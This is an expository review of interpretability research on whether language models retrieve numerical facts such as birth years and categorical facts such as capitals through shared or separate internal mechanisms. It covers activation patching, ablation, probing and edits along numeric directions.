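# Numerical and categorical fact retrieval in language models: one mechanism or several?

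## What the question asks and how recall is traced inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It can complete "Karl Popper was born in" with a year, 1902, and "The capital of France is" with a name, Paris. Neither answer is in the prompt, so both must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this parametric recall, and they disagree about whether a model retrieves years and names from its weights in the same way.

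Each fact considered here has a subject (Karl Popper), a relation (year of birth) and an answer (1902). A numerical fact has a year or a quantity as its answer, such as a population or a count. A categorical fact has a name or label with no inherent order, such as a person, a capital or a language. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, draw a similar line, counting a property as numeric if a value with a unit is the natural way to describe it. They also note that earlier work on how models represent facts had mostly dealt with relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland.

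For the two kinds of recall to have separate mechanisms, the model's processing between prompt and answer would have to differ because the answer is a number. Comparing Popper's birth year with France's capital can't settle this alone. Popper is a person and France is a country, the sentences are worded differently, and France's capital probably appears in training text far more often than Popper's birth year. Any of these differences could change what happens inside the model.

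### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or runs of digits. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that every component takes its input from and adds its output to.

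The components are of two kinds. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP, the feed-forward block of a layer, transforms the information at a single position and has no access to the others. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write one layer's work as a sum:

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

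Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_t^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m_t^{(l)}$ is what its MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

In the Popper prompt, the name comes first and the model must give the year after "in", so attention must carry information from the name to "in". Each layer only adds terms to the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a single term and see how the answer changes. A circuit is a set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task.

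### Patching one fact into another

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with another and records how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
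3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component helps produce that answer. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones the fact passes through. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so the results leave out whatever the model does for every sentence about a location.

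Stolfo and colleagues turn the change into a number, the indirect effect. Let $r$ be the answer to the prompt that supplies the activation (Paris) and $r'$ the answer to the prompt that receives it (Rome). Write $p$ for the probabilities before the patch and $p_z$ for those after patching component $z$. Slightly rearranged, their formula is:

$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_z(r)}{p(r)} + \frac{p(r')}{p_z(r')}\right] - 1$$

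Suppose a patch raises the probability of Paris from 2% to 10% and lowers that of Rome from 60% to 40%. The first ratio is 5 and the second is 1.5. Half their sum is 3.25, and subtracting 1 gives an indirect effect of 2.25. A patch that changes nothing scores zero. Because the formula uses ratios, an answer whose probability starts close to zero can produce a very large score. Comparisons between years and capitals therefore need caution, because a model may spread its probability over many neighbouring years, leaving little for each. Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' logits, scaled so that 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is full recovery.

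How the experimenter disturbs the prompt also matters. Some studies add random noise to the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another subject. Zhang and Nanda tried both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. With noise, the effect of the MLPs peaked sharply around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak nearly vanished. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Measures of how concentrated a task is in a few components, such as the Gini coefficient, therefore also depend on which method is used.

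The effect of a patch also depends on the token position. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched activations between prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" in four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, patching at the country token switched the answer 90–100% of the time, while patching at the final token switched it about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. A failed patch at one position is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the layer.

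Activation patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and this is the limitation that matters most for years and names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that distinguish the two politicians but miss any that set up the answer as a country. Similarly, swapping Popper for another philosopher would miss a component that prepares the model to output a year, because it would do the same thing in both runs. Finding that component would require holding the subject fixed and varying the relation, for example by comparing "Karl Popper was born in the year" with "Karl Popper was born in the city of".

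Patching can also put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many intervention methods. How much harm this does is less clear. According to the literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

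### Ablation and probing

Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, to test what the model can no longer do. It is less specific than patching because setting a component to zero removes everything it carried, including any information that the prompt is in English or is about a person, and losing any of that could reduce accuracy. An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect.

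Ablation can still be very selective. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that suppressing certain single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B erases recall about one entity and leaves recall about others intact. That result separates facts by subject. To separate them by kind of answer, an experimenter would want a double dissociation, in which removing one set of components harms only recall of years and removing another harms only recall of names.

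In probing, the experimenter saves activations for many subjects without intervening on the model, then trains a small classifier or regression on them to predict a fact such as year of birth. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. For this reason, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used causal methods to study years in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, and Heinzerling and Inui followed their regressions with edits to the activations.

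Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a probe can rely on different internal features from those that determine the model's output. They trained a probe for toxic content in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and traced which features fed the probe and which fed the next token. Removing features that fed only the probe cut its score from about 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the token. Removing features that fed only the output changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the token in a quarter of cases. A birth-year probe may not behave like a toxicity probe, but when a probe can read a birth year, the same test is needed to check whether the model uses the probe's features to answer.

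### Three meanings of "separate"

Claims that a model handles numbers separately can mean quite different things.

In the plainest sense, "several mechanisms" means that some heads, MLPs or neurons retrieve years and others retrieve names. Whether this is true can depend on the size of the components compared. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. With circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit (5.4 points with a second way of finding circuits). The difference was far larger with circuits made of individual neurons. So two tasks can share nearly all their MLP blocks but few of the neurons inside them.

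Overlap figures are also unreliable because they can change with the model and the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani's two methods, applied to the same task, found circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one of the methods gave 0.56 for circuits of different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) measures overlap as the proportion of components that two circuits share, but does not claim to have fully settled how to quantify their similarity. Its comparison of the ten most important heads for each of two tasks found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL.

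A second possibility is that the same components handle both kinds of fact but represent them differently. An MLP might write years as positions along a line, with later years further along, and capitals as unrelated directions. Finding such a line would not show whether any heads or MLPs handle only years.

Or the algorithm, meaning the sequence of steps, might differ. A model could fetch a capital in one lookup but reach a birth year by narrowing it down, first to an era and then to a year. Both procedures could run on the same components, and a single procedure could run on different components for years and for names. Knowing whether two kinds of fact share components therefore doesn't establish whether they share an algorithm.

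No published study seems to have patched or ablated matched numerical and categorical recall within one model, so most of the evidence is indirect. The closest study is *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, in which Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on facts that included invented capitals, populations and birth years. A model that had learned "The capital of X is Y" often failed on the prompt "- Capital of X:". Adding a particular vector to the residual stream just before the answer fixed this. For capitals, accuracy rose from zero to 0.921 with a vector derived from capital facts and to 0.910 with one derived from birth-year facts. For birth years, the corresponding figures were 0.971 and 0.969.

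This is good evidence that capitals and birth years share a representation of how the request is worded, at least in a model of 410 million parameters. The experiment doesn't show where the model stores the two kinds of fact or how it retrieves them. Jang and colleagues also built each vector in a model trained on the corresponding kind of fact, so they did not compare the two kinds of recall within a single model.

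### Where the two classes blur

The definitions sort facts by their answers, and the answers do not always fall neatly on one side.

Years are ordered, but a model may handle a year as a single vocabulary item, or token, much as it does a common name. Hanna and colleagues report that GPT-2 has single tokens for frequent years, such as those of the twentieth century and multiples of 100, and splits rarer years in two, so 1700 is one token but 1732 is "17" and "32". *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, distinguishes four treatments of numbers, from splitting every digit to learning the splits from the training data. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen and early Llama models among those that give each digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for numbers of up to three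 digits, so a four-digit year takes at least two tokens.

Tokenization affects what an experiment measures, because most patching studies score the first token of the answer. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the first token of Popper's birth year is "1", as it is for almost everyone born in the past thousand years. The first token of "Paris" narrows down the answer much more. The problem is worse for populations. Heinzerling and Inui's data gives the population of the Turkish city of Akhisar as 173,026, which takes six tokens when split into digits. Stolfo and colleagues had the same problem in their work on arithmetic and allowed only single-digit results for LLaMA.

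Paris is a categorical answer, but the city also has a latitude and a longitude, which Heinzerling and Inui treat as numeric properties. A model's representations of cities could reflect their locations even if it outputs only their names. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) includes a relation for the century in which a person was born. Its answers have an order, like years, but there are only a few of them, as with many categorical relations. Relations in either class can have few or many distinct answers, so a difference between birth years and capitals could come from the number of possible answers, called the answer range, instead of from one being numerical.

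### Recalling a number is not the only way to produce one

A model can also output a number by copying it from the prompt, comparing it with another number or calculating it. Experiments on these tasks are more common than experiments on numerical recall, but their results may not apply to recall.

Hanna and colleagues studied comparison using prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which GPT-2 should favour endings above 32. The starting year is in the prompt and many endings are acceptable, so the model doesn't have to recall any particular war. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) uses two kinds of prompt for the same entities. In one, the model gives a single quantity, such as a city's population, and in the other it chooses between two entities.

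Stolfo and colleagues give the most useful contrast because they applied the same patching procedure to calculation, copying and factual recall in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each task, they calculated the share of the MLPs' total effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from the later layers at the final token. This share was 40.2% for arithmetic with two numbers, 8.7% for prompts that state how many of each of two items Paul has and then ask about one of them, and 4.2% for factual prompts, such as one that gives a capital and asks for its country. For the factual prompts, the main effect was in early layers at the subject's tokens.

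Copying and calculating both produce a number, but copying looks much more like factual recall on this measure. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the late MLPs are active because of the processing arithmetic requires, not because the answer is a number. More recently, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) finds largely distinct circuits for arithmetic and linguistic tasks in five models. But comparing arithmetic with recalling capital cities changes both the kind of answer and the work needed to reach it. Recalling a birth year requires no arithmetic, so Stolfo and colleagues' figures give little reason to expect the arithmetic pattern there.

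## The view that all facts share one recall pathway

Recalling a birth year takes no calculation, so the simplest hypothesis is that a model retrieves it the same way it retrieves a country's capital. The best-known accounts of factual recall fit this hypothesis well because they describe a route from subject to answer in which no step depends on whether the answer is a number.

### From causal tracing to three stages

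The view builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores saved activations one at a time. Restoring middle-layer MLP activations at the subject's tokens did the most to recover the answer. To check this, Meng and colleagues edited MLP weights to change individual facts, and the edits worked best when they targeted the subject's last token.

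The exact layers are less certain. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle MLPs depends heavily on the noise, and Hase and colleagues changed facts by editing weights outside the layers that tracing had identified.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", their account has three stages:

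1. At "Music", the last token of the subject, early MLPs add information related to the company to the residual stream.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, ownership, to the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched vector at "Music".

For the first stage, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores over the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention output instead cut it by less than 30%.

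To test the second stage, they stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens across a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, with the effect appearing in later layers. Part of this drop came from blocking the first token, which these models rely on heavily in any prompt. When the final position could still attend to it, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%.

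The evidence for extraction comes from what each layer adds at the final position. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates.

This account gives a good reason to expect years and names to share at least the first stage. In "Karl Popper was born in the year", attention at "Popper" can't reach the words that follow, so whatever the MLPs add there can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt calls for a year or a city.

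The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found direct evidence of this in Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. Their data covered 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. A classifier built from the weights of a single attention head could identify an athlete's sport from the model's activations. It still worked fairly well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model had retrieved the sport even without a question about it.

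This argument doesn't rule out the MLPs adding Popper's birth year and birthplace at the same token but using different neurons and formats for each. It also doesn't apply to prompts like "The capital of France is", where the relation comes first. However, Geva and colleagues compared the two word orders and found that subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both.

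### Four contributions to one score

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, accept that MLPs enrich the subject but give a messier account of extraction. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could estimate how much each component directly adds to the logit of each possible answer. They could also split a head's contribution according to the tokens it reads from. They found four mechanisms:

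- Subject heads read from the subject and raise facts about it, including irrelevant ones. Some raise "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
- Relation heads read from the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the final position also raise many answers that fit the relation.

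The table gives an example, with invented scores, of how these mechanisms combine. It lists each mechanism's contribution to three candidate answers for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The most likely answer would be Rome from the subject heads alone, and Spain from either the relation heads or the MLPs alone. The mixed heads alone would make Italy most likely, but with a probability of only 58% among these three candidates. Adding the contributions of all four mechanisms gives Italy a probability of 87%, because Italy is the only candidate that every mechanism raises substantially.

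In the real model, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs, excluding several components that suppress it. They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution and measured the loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. For landmarks and their countries, the loss rose by 250% without the subject heads, 710% without the relation heads, 375% without the mixed heads and 207% without the MLPs.

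The balance was very different for other relations. Removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17% for athletes' sports, and removing the relation heads raised it by only 11% for the main nutrient in a food. Because all of these answers are categorical, finding yet another balance for birth years in a similar experiment would, on its own, be poor evidence of a separate mechanism for numbers.

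The additive account extends naturally to years. For "Karl Popper was born in the year", subject heads might raise 1902 along with "Vienna" and "philosophy", while relation heads and MLPs raise years in general. Only 1902 would get both contributions. The model would use the same algorithm as for the Colosseum, but not necessarily the same heads. Chughtai and colleagues found one relation head that matters for both sports and countries, and a subject head that extracts basketball but no other sport. A model could easily have relation heads that raise only years.

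There is some evidence of this kind of specialisation among categorical facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) compared how GPT-2 small names a country's capital and a product's developer. One important attention head was active for capitals but not for developers, while another was active for both.

Lv and colleagues also disagree with Geva and colleagues about the last stage. In their account, attention mostly carries "France" itself to the final position, where a late MLP turns it into "Paris". The balance between attention and MLPs may also depend on the model, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models concentrate recall more in attention than in MLPs.

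The recall mechanism may also depend on model size. In Pythia 2.8B, relation heads raised much the same answers regardless of subject. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it read only from the relation's tokens. Earlier attention had copied information about the athlete to those tokens. When the researchers blocked that copying, the head raised the same sports for everyone. They expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so the four mechanisms may not describe current frontier models well, even for categorical facts.

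### The relation takes effect before the subject

Geva and colleagues found that relation information reaches the final position before subject information. Agarwal measured this gap in four models with different architectures or sizes, using eight families of prompts. At every second layer, he copied the final token's activation from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed.

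The relation test uses two prompts with the same subject. Copying from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" succeeds if the model answers "French". The entity test ("entity" is Agarwal's term for the subject) uses two prompts with the same relation. Copying from "The capital of Japan is" into "The capital of France is" succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Agarwal defined the onset as the first tested layer where more than 40% of copies succeeded both at that layer and at the next tested one.

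| Model | Layers in model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The relation took effect first in every model, by 31–44% of the model's depth. The order held at thresholds of 20%, 30% and 50%, but the gap changed a good deal. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it shrank from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rose from 40% to 50%.

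In a control that separates the relation from the answer, Agarwal copied the activation from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". At the best middle layer in each model, 79–86% of such copies produced the equivalent of "French", and at most 11% produced the equivalent of "Japanese". So the middle layers carry something like a request for a language, which the model can apply to a different country. Copying at later layers increasingly transferred the original prompt's answer instead.

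The eight families cover capitals, official languages, chemical symbols, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites and comparatives. Since the order holds on average across both facts and word forms, it would be surprising if the order were reversed for birth years. However, the reported entity onsets are averages over all eight families, so one family's timing could differ. An order this general is also weak evidence for shared components, because a model could identify the relation first and then use separate heads to retrieve years and names.

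The relation test would be useful for numerical facts because it could find the components that prepare a model to output a year, which swapping subjects misses. Copying between "Karl Popper was born in the year" and "Karl Popper was born in the city of" could also show whether a request for a number takes effect at the same layer as a request for a name. Agarwal did not make this comparison because none of his families has numerical answers.

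### A selector that ignores what it selects

A small artificial model shows how a single mechanism could serve every relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* includes experiments with one-layer transformers trained on invented facts about 4,096 subjects. The facts covered up to 16 relations, each of which paired every subject with a random answer from the same pool.

The paper first proves that a simple design can store such facts. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, each subject's vector needs only

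$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions. The vector has one block for each relation, and each block holds a code for the answer. An MLP then keeps the block that the relation asks for and discards the rest. If Popper were one of the subjects, his vector would hold his birth year in one block and his birthplace in another, and the same MLP would select between them.

To test whether trained models had learned something similar, the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones. They rewrote the subjects' vectors to encode the new answers but left the MLP unchanged. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so the MLP had learned to select an answer by its relation, whatever the answer was.

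This is probably the clearest demonstration that one mechanism could handle every kind of answer, but it doesn't show that real models work this way with numbers. The answers were arbitrary symbols from a shared pool, so the model had nothing to treat as a number. The researchers acknowledge that real answers come in types and expect the best arrangement of vectors to reflect such regularities. Birth years, for example, could be placed in order along a direction, even if the selection step stayed the same.

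### None of the evidence comes from numerical facts

The case for one pathway is weakened by the fairly narrow range of facts covered in the studies behind it. For example, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick) examines how models choose between a remembered fact and a prompt that contradicts it, but uses only world capitals.

| Study | What the prompts ask for | Kind of answer |
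|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues; Geva and colleagues | Facts from the CounterFact dataset, such as owners, headquarters and fields of work | Names and labels in the published examples |
| Chughtai and colleagues | University, sport, league, nutrient, manufacturer, capital, city, continent, a landmark's country, a person's country | Names and labels |
| Google DeepMind | An athlete's sport | Three labels |
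| Lv and colleagues | Capitals and product developers | Names |
| Yu and colleagues | Capitals | Names |
| Agarwal | Capitals, languages, chemical symbols and five kinds of word form | Names, symbols and words |
| *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (trained toy models) | Invented relations | Arbitrary symbols |

So these studies assume, without showing, that the pathway extends to years and counts. The gap comes partly from their methods. Chughtai and colleagues wanted prompts with one clear answer, nearly identifiable from its first token. They also excluded answers whose first token was a single character, which would rule out birth years in any model that splits numbers into digits. They say their requirements mostly restricted them to "very categorical facts". The absence of numerical facts therefore doesn't suggest that anyone tried them and found a different mechanism.

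The highest-scoring tokens that Geva and colleagues read from subjects' vectors include a few years, such as "2020" for Iron Man and "2016" for Chromecast, Google's streaming device. This suggests that enrichment can add years as well as names. But Chromecast went on sale in 2013, so "2016" is more likely a loose association than a recalled launch date. The Wikipedia measure doesn't distinguish loose associations from recalled dates, since it counts any year that appears in the paragraphs about the subject. It also drops tokens of fewer than three characters, which excludes most small counts.

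Recall of years seems most likely to differ from recall of other facts at the extraction step. In 30.2% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer. One such head links "iPod" to "Apple", and another links "van", in the name of a Dutch theologian, to "Amsterdam". Names often contain clues to a nationality or a manufacturer but rarely to a year of birth, so these links probably help models less with birth years. But names also rarely contain clues to the university where someone teaches, even though that fact is categorical.

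## The view that numerical facts are stored in a form of their own

The studies behind the single-pathway view almost never asked a model for a number. Researchers who did ask for numbers started from the fact that quantities, unlike names, have an order. If a model's activations reflect this order, the model represents a birth year in a form that it can't use for a capital city.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model stores numerical facts in a form of their own. Birth years appear as scattered mentions in text, so a model could link Popper to "1902" just as it links France to "Paris", without representing 1902 as close to 1903. But Heinzerling and Inui expected models to capture the order of years, because models that generalise well should have representations that mirror the structure of their data, and many studies suggest that models represent concepts as directions in activation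 space. So they looked for a small number of directions along which years increase.

### Finding a direction for birth years

Heinzerling and Inui took six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the number it gave, whether or not it was right. They also saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

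An activation in Llama 2 13B, a Meta model, has 5,120 dimensions, so an ordinary regression on 1,000 people could match every birth year by chance. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares instead. This method finds the direction along which activations covary most with birth years, then a second direction that adds to the prediction, and so on up to $k$ directions. It then predicts the year from each person's position along those directions alone. Let the rows of $X$ be the activations and the columns of $W$ the directions, with activations and years both measured from their averages. The prediction is

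$$\hat{y} = XWc$$

where $c$ gives the weight of each direction. The fit is scored by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_e (y_e - \hat{y}_e)^2}{\sum_e (y_e - \bar{y})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Property (Llama 2 13B) | Best $R^2$ | Directions used | Directions needed for 95% of the best $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
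| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the numbers or used random activations, they found nothing predictive. Elevation had the worst fit in all four models they tested.

An $R^2$ of 0.91 can still leave large errors in individual birth years, because the sample includes people born centuries apart. If their birth years had a standard deviation of 100 years, the typical error would be 30 years. An estimate with that error could place Popper in roughly the right era but would be too imprecise to give his birth year, 1902.

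In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark had already found that Llama 2's activations predict locations and dates. According to Heinzerling and Inui, the subspaces in that work had 50 to 100 dimensions, compared with 2 to 17 for those found with partial least squares.

The words "In what year was" come before the name, so the activation at "Popper" could already reflect a request for a year. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) compared such questions with prompts that contained only the name. Without the question, the average rank correlation between predicted and true values fell from 0.82 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.77 to 0.73 in Qwen2.5-32B. So most of the readable numerical information is present without the question. This fits the enrichment stage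 in Geva and colleagues' account, with numbers among what the model adds to a subject's vector.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Heinzerling and Inui edited activations along them and recorded the new answers. They called a representation monotonic if moving further along a direction $\vec{u}$ always corresponds to a larger number. For three people with birth years $q_h > q_i > q_j$, this means

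$$\vec{x}_h - \vec{x}_j = \alpha_{hj}\vec{u}, \qquad \vec{x}_i - \vec{x}_j = \alpha_{ij}\vec{u}, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij} > 0$$

where $\vec{x}$ is a person's representation. Only the order has to match, so the spacing between years can be uneven.

They edited one direction at a time, across five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name, to reduce the chance that later processing would undo the change. The strength of the edit ran from −1 to 1, with 0 leaving the model alone. These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper's birth year:

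| Strength of edit | Along the first direction | Along the fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Along the fifth direction, the year never moves the wrong way, although it reaches 2012, after Popper's death in 1994. Along the first, later years come out in order but earlier ones don't. The answer falls to 1882, rises to 1883, drops to 1619 for four steps, jumps back to 1888 and then falls to 1815. The jumps may occur because Llama 2 writes years one digit at a time, and changing the second digit alone moves the answer by at least a century.

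Heinzerling and Inui scored each direction with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the edits with the order of the answers. For Popper, the first direction scored 0.91, the fifth 0.98 and the sixth only 0.39. The fifth direction therefore gave smoother control over the answers than the first, even though the first covaries most with birth years.

Population edits had more erratic effects. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. A small push towards larger populations raised this into the millions, and stronger pushes gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui note that these figures match the populations of China and the world at some point, so the model may be producing numbers that are common in its training text.

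For 100 new people or places per property, the average correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population, 0.55 for longitude and 0.88 for elevation, which had by far the worst $R^2$. How well a regression can predict a property is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit can control it. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the change, so a high correlation doesn't mean that an edit can produce a chosen value.

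### Side effects on other numbers

A birth-year direction might be a scale for birth years only, or it might be a general scale from small to large. If it is general, pushing activations along it should raise the model's answer to any numerical question. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by editing activations along one property's direction while asking the model about another property.

The mean correlation was 0.65 for the property they targeted and 0.53 for the others in Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. They suggest that the smaller model mostly uses a shared scale and converts a position on it into a year or a population depending on the question, while the larger model may combine a shared scale with directions specific to each property. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more work. The contrast between the models is also uncertain, because the 13B model's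 scores for longitude and population are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.85 and a reported spread of only 0.07.

Real relationships between properties make the side effects harder to interpret. Someone born in 1957 can't have died in 1940, so an edit that moves a birth year arguably should move the death year too. Birth-year edits did move death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Takagi and colleagues found that birth years in Wikidata have a correlation of 0.96 with death years and 0.98 with the years people's careers began.

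For places, the real correlations are mostly below 0.3 in absolute value, with area and population the main exception at 0.57. Correlations this weak seem unable to explain large side effects, but they could explain small, consistent ones, which would still score high because Spearman's correlation ignores the size of a change. Edits across different kinds of subject would be a better test. A town has no birth year, so if a birth-year edit raised a town's elevation, a real relationship between the two would be an unlikely explanation. The averages combine such pairs with pairs that are related in reality, such as birth year and death year.

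Takagi and colleagues tried to remove the effect of real relationships between properties. They trained a predictor on one property, applied it to another, and used partial correlation to discount whatever the link between the two could explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, a predictor trained on career starts predicted birth years better than one trained on birth years did. Its predictions still correlated with birth years at above 0.4 when career starts were held constant, but with career starts at below 0.2 when birth years were held constant. It had apparently learned to detect birth years. Predictors for area partly detected population in a similar way.

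Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store frequently mentioned properties more strongly, and that predictors for rarer properties pick up these frequent ones. They found no single subspace that represents every numerical property, so the evidence favours partial sharing. However, they did not edit activations, so the model may not use the overlap that their predictors found.

### Which directions does the model use?

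Birth years also matter for questions whose answer is not a number. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", using only people whose birth years the model could give correctly. Llama 3 8B got about 75% of birth-year and death-year comparisons right, but only 56% of latitude comparisons, where guessing would score about 50%.

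They then pushed the second name's activation along the first direction from partial least squares. This changed far more answers about birth and death years than pushing in a random direction did, but the difference was small for latitude. The effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers, perhaps because attention had already carried the information away from the name. Birth-year edits also changed answers in a Mistral and a Qwen model.

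This is good evidence that recalling a birth year and comparing two birth years draw on some of the same information. However, El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, in either direction. Making Messi's birth later should only change answers from "no" to "yes", and testing whether it does would be more convincing.

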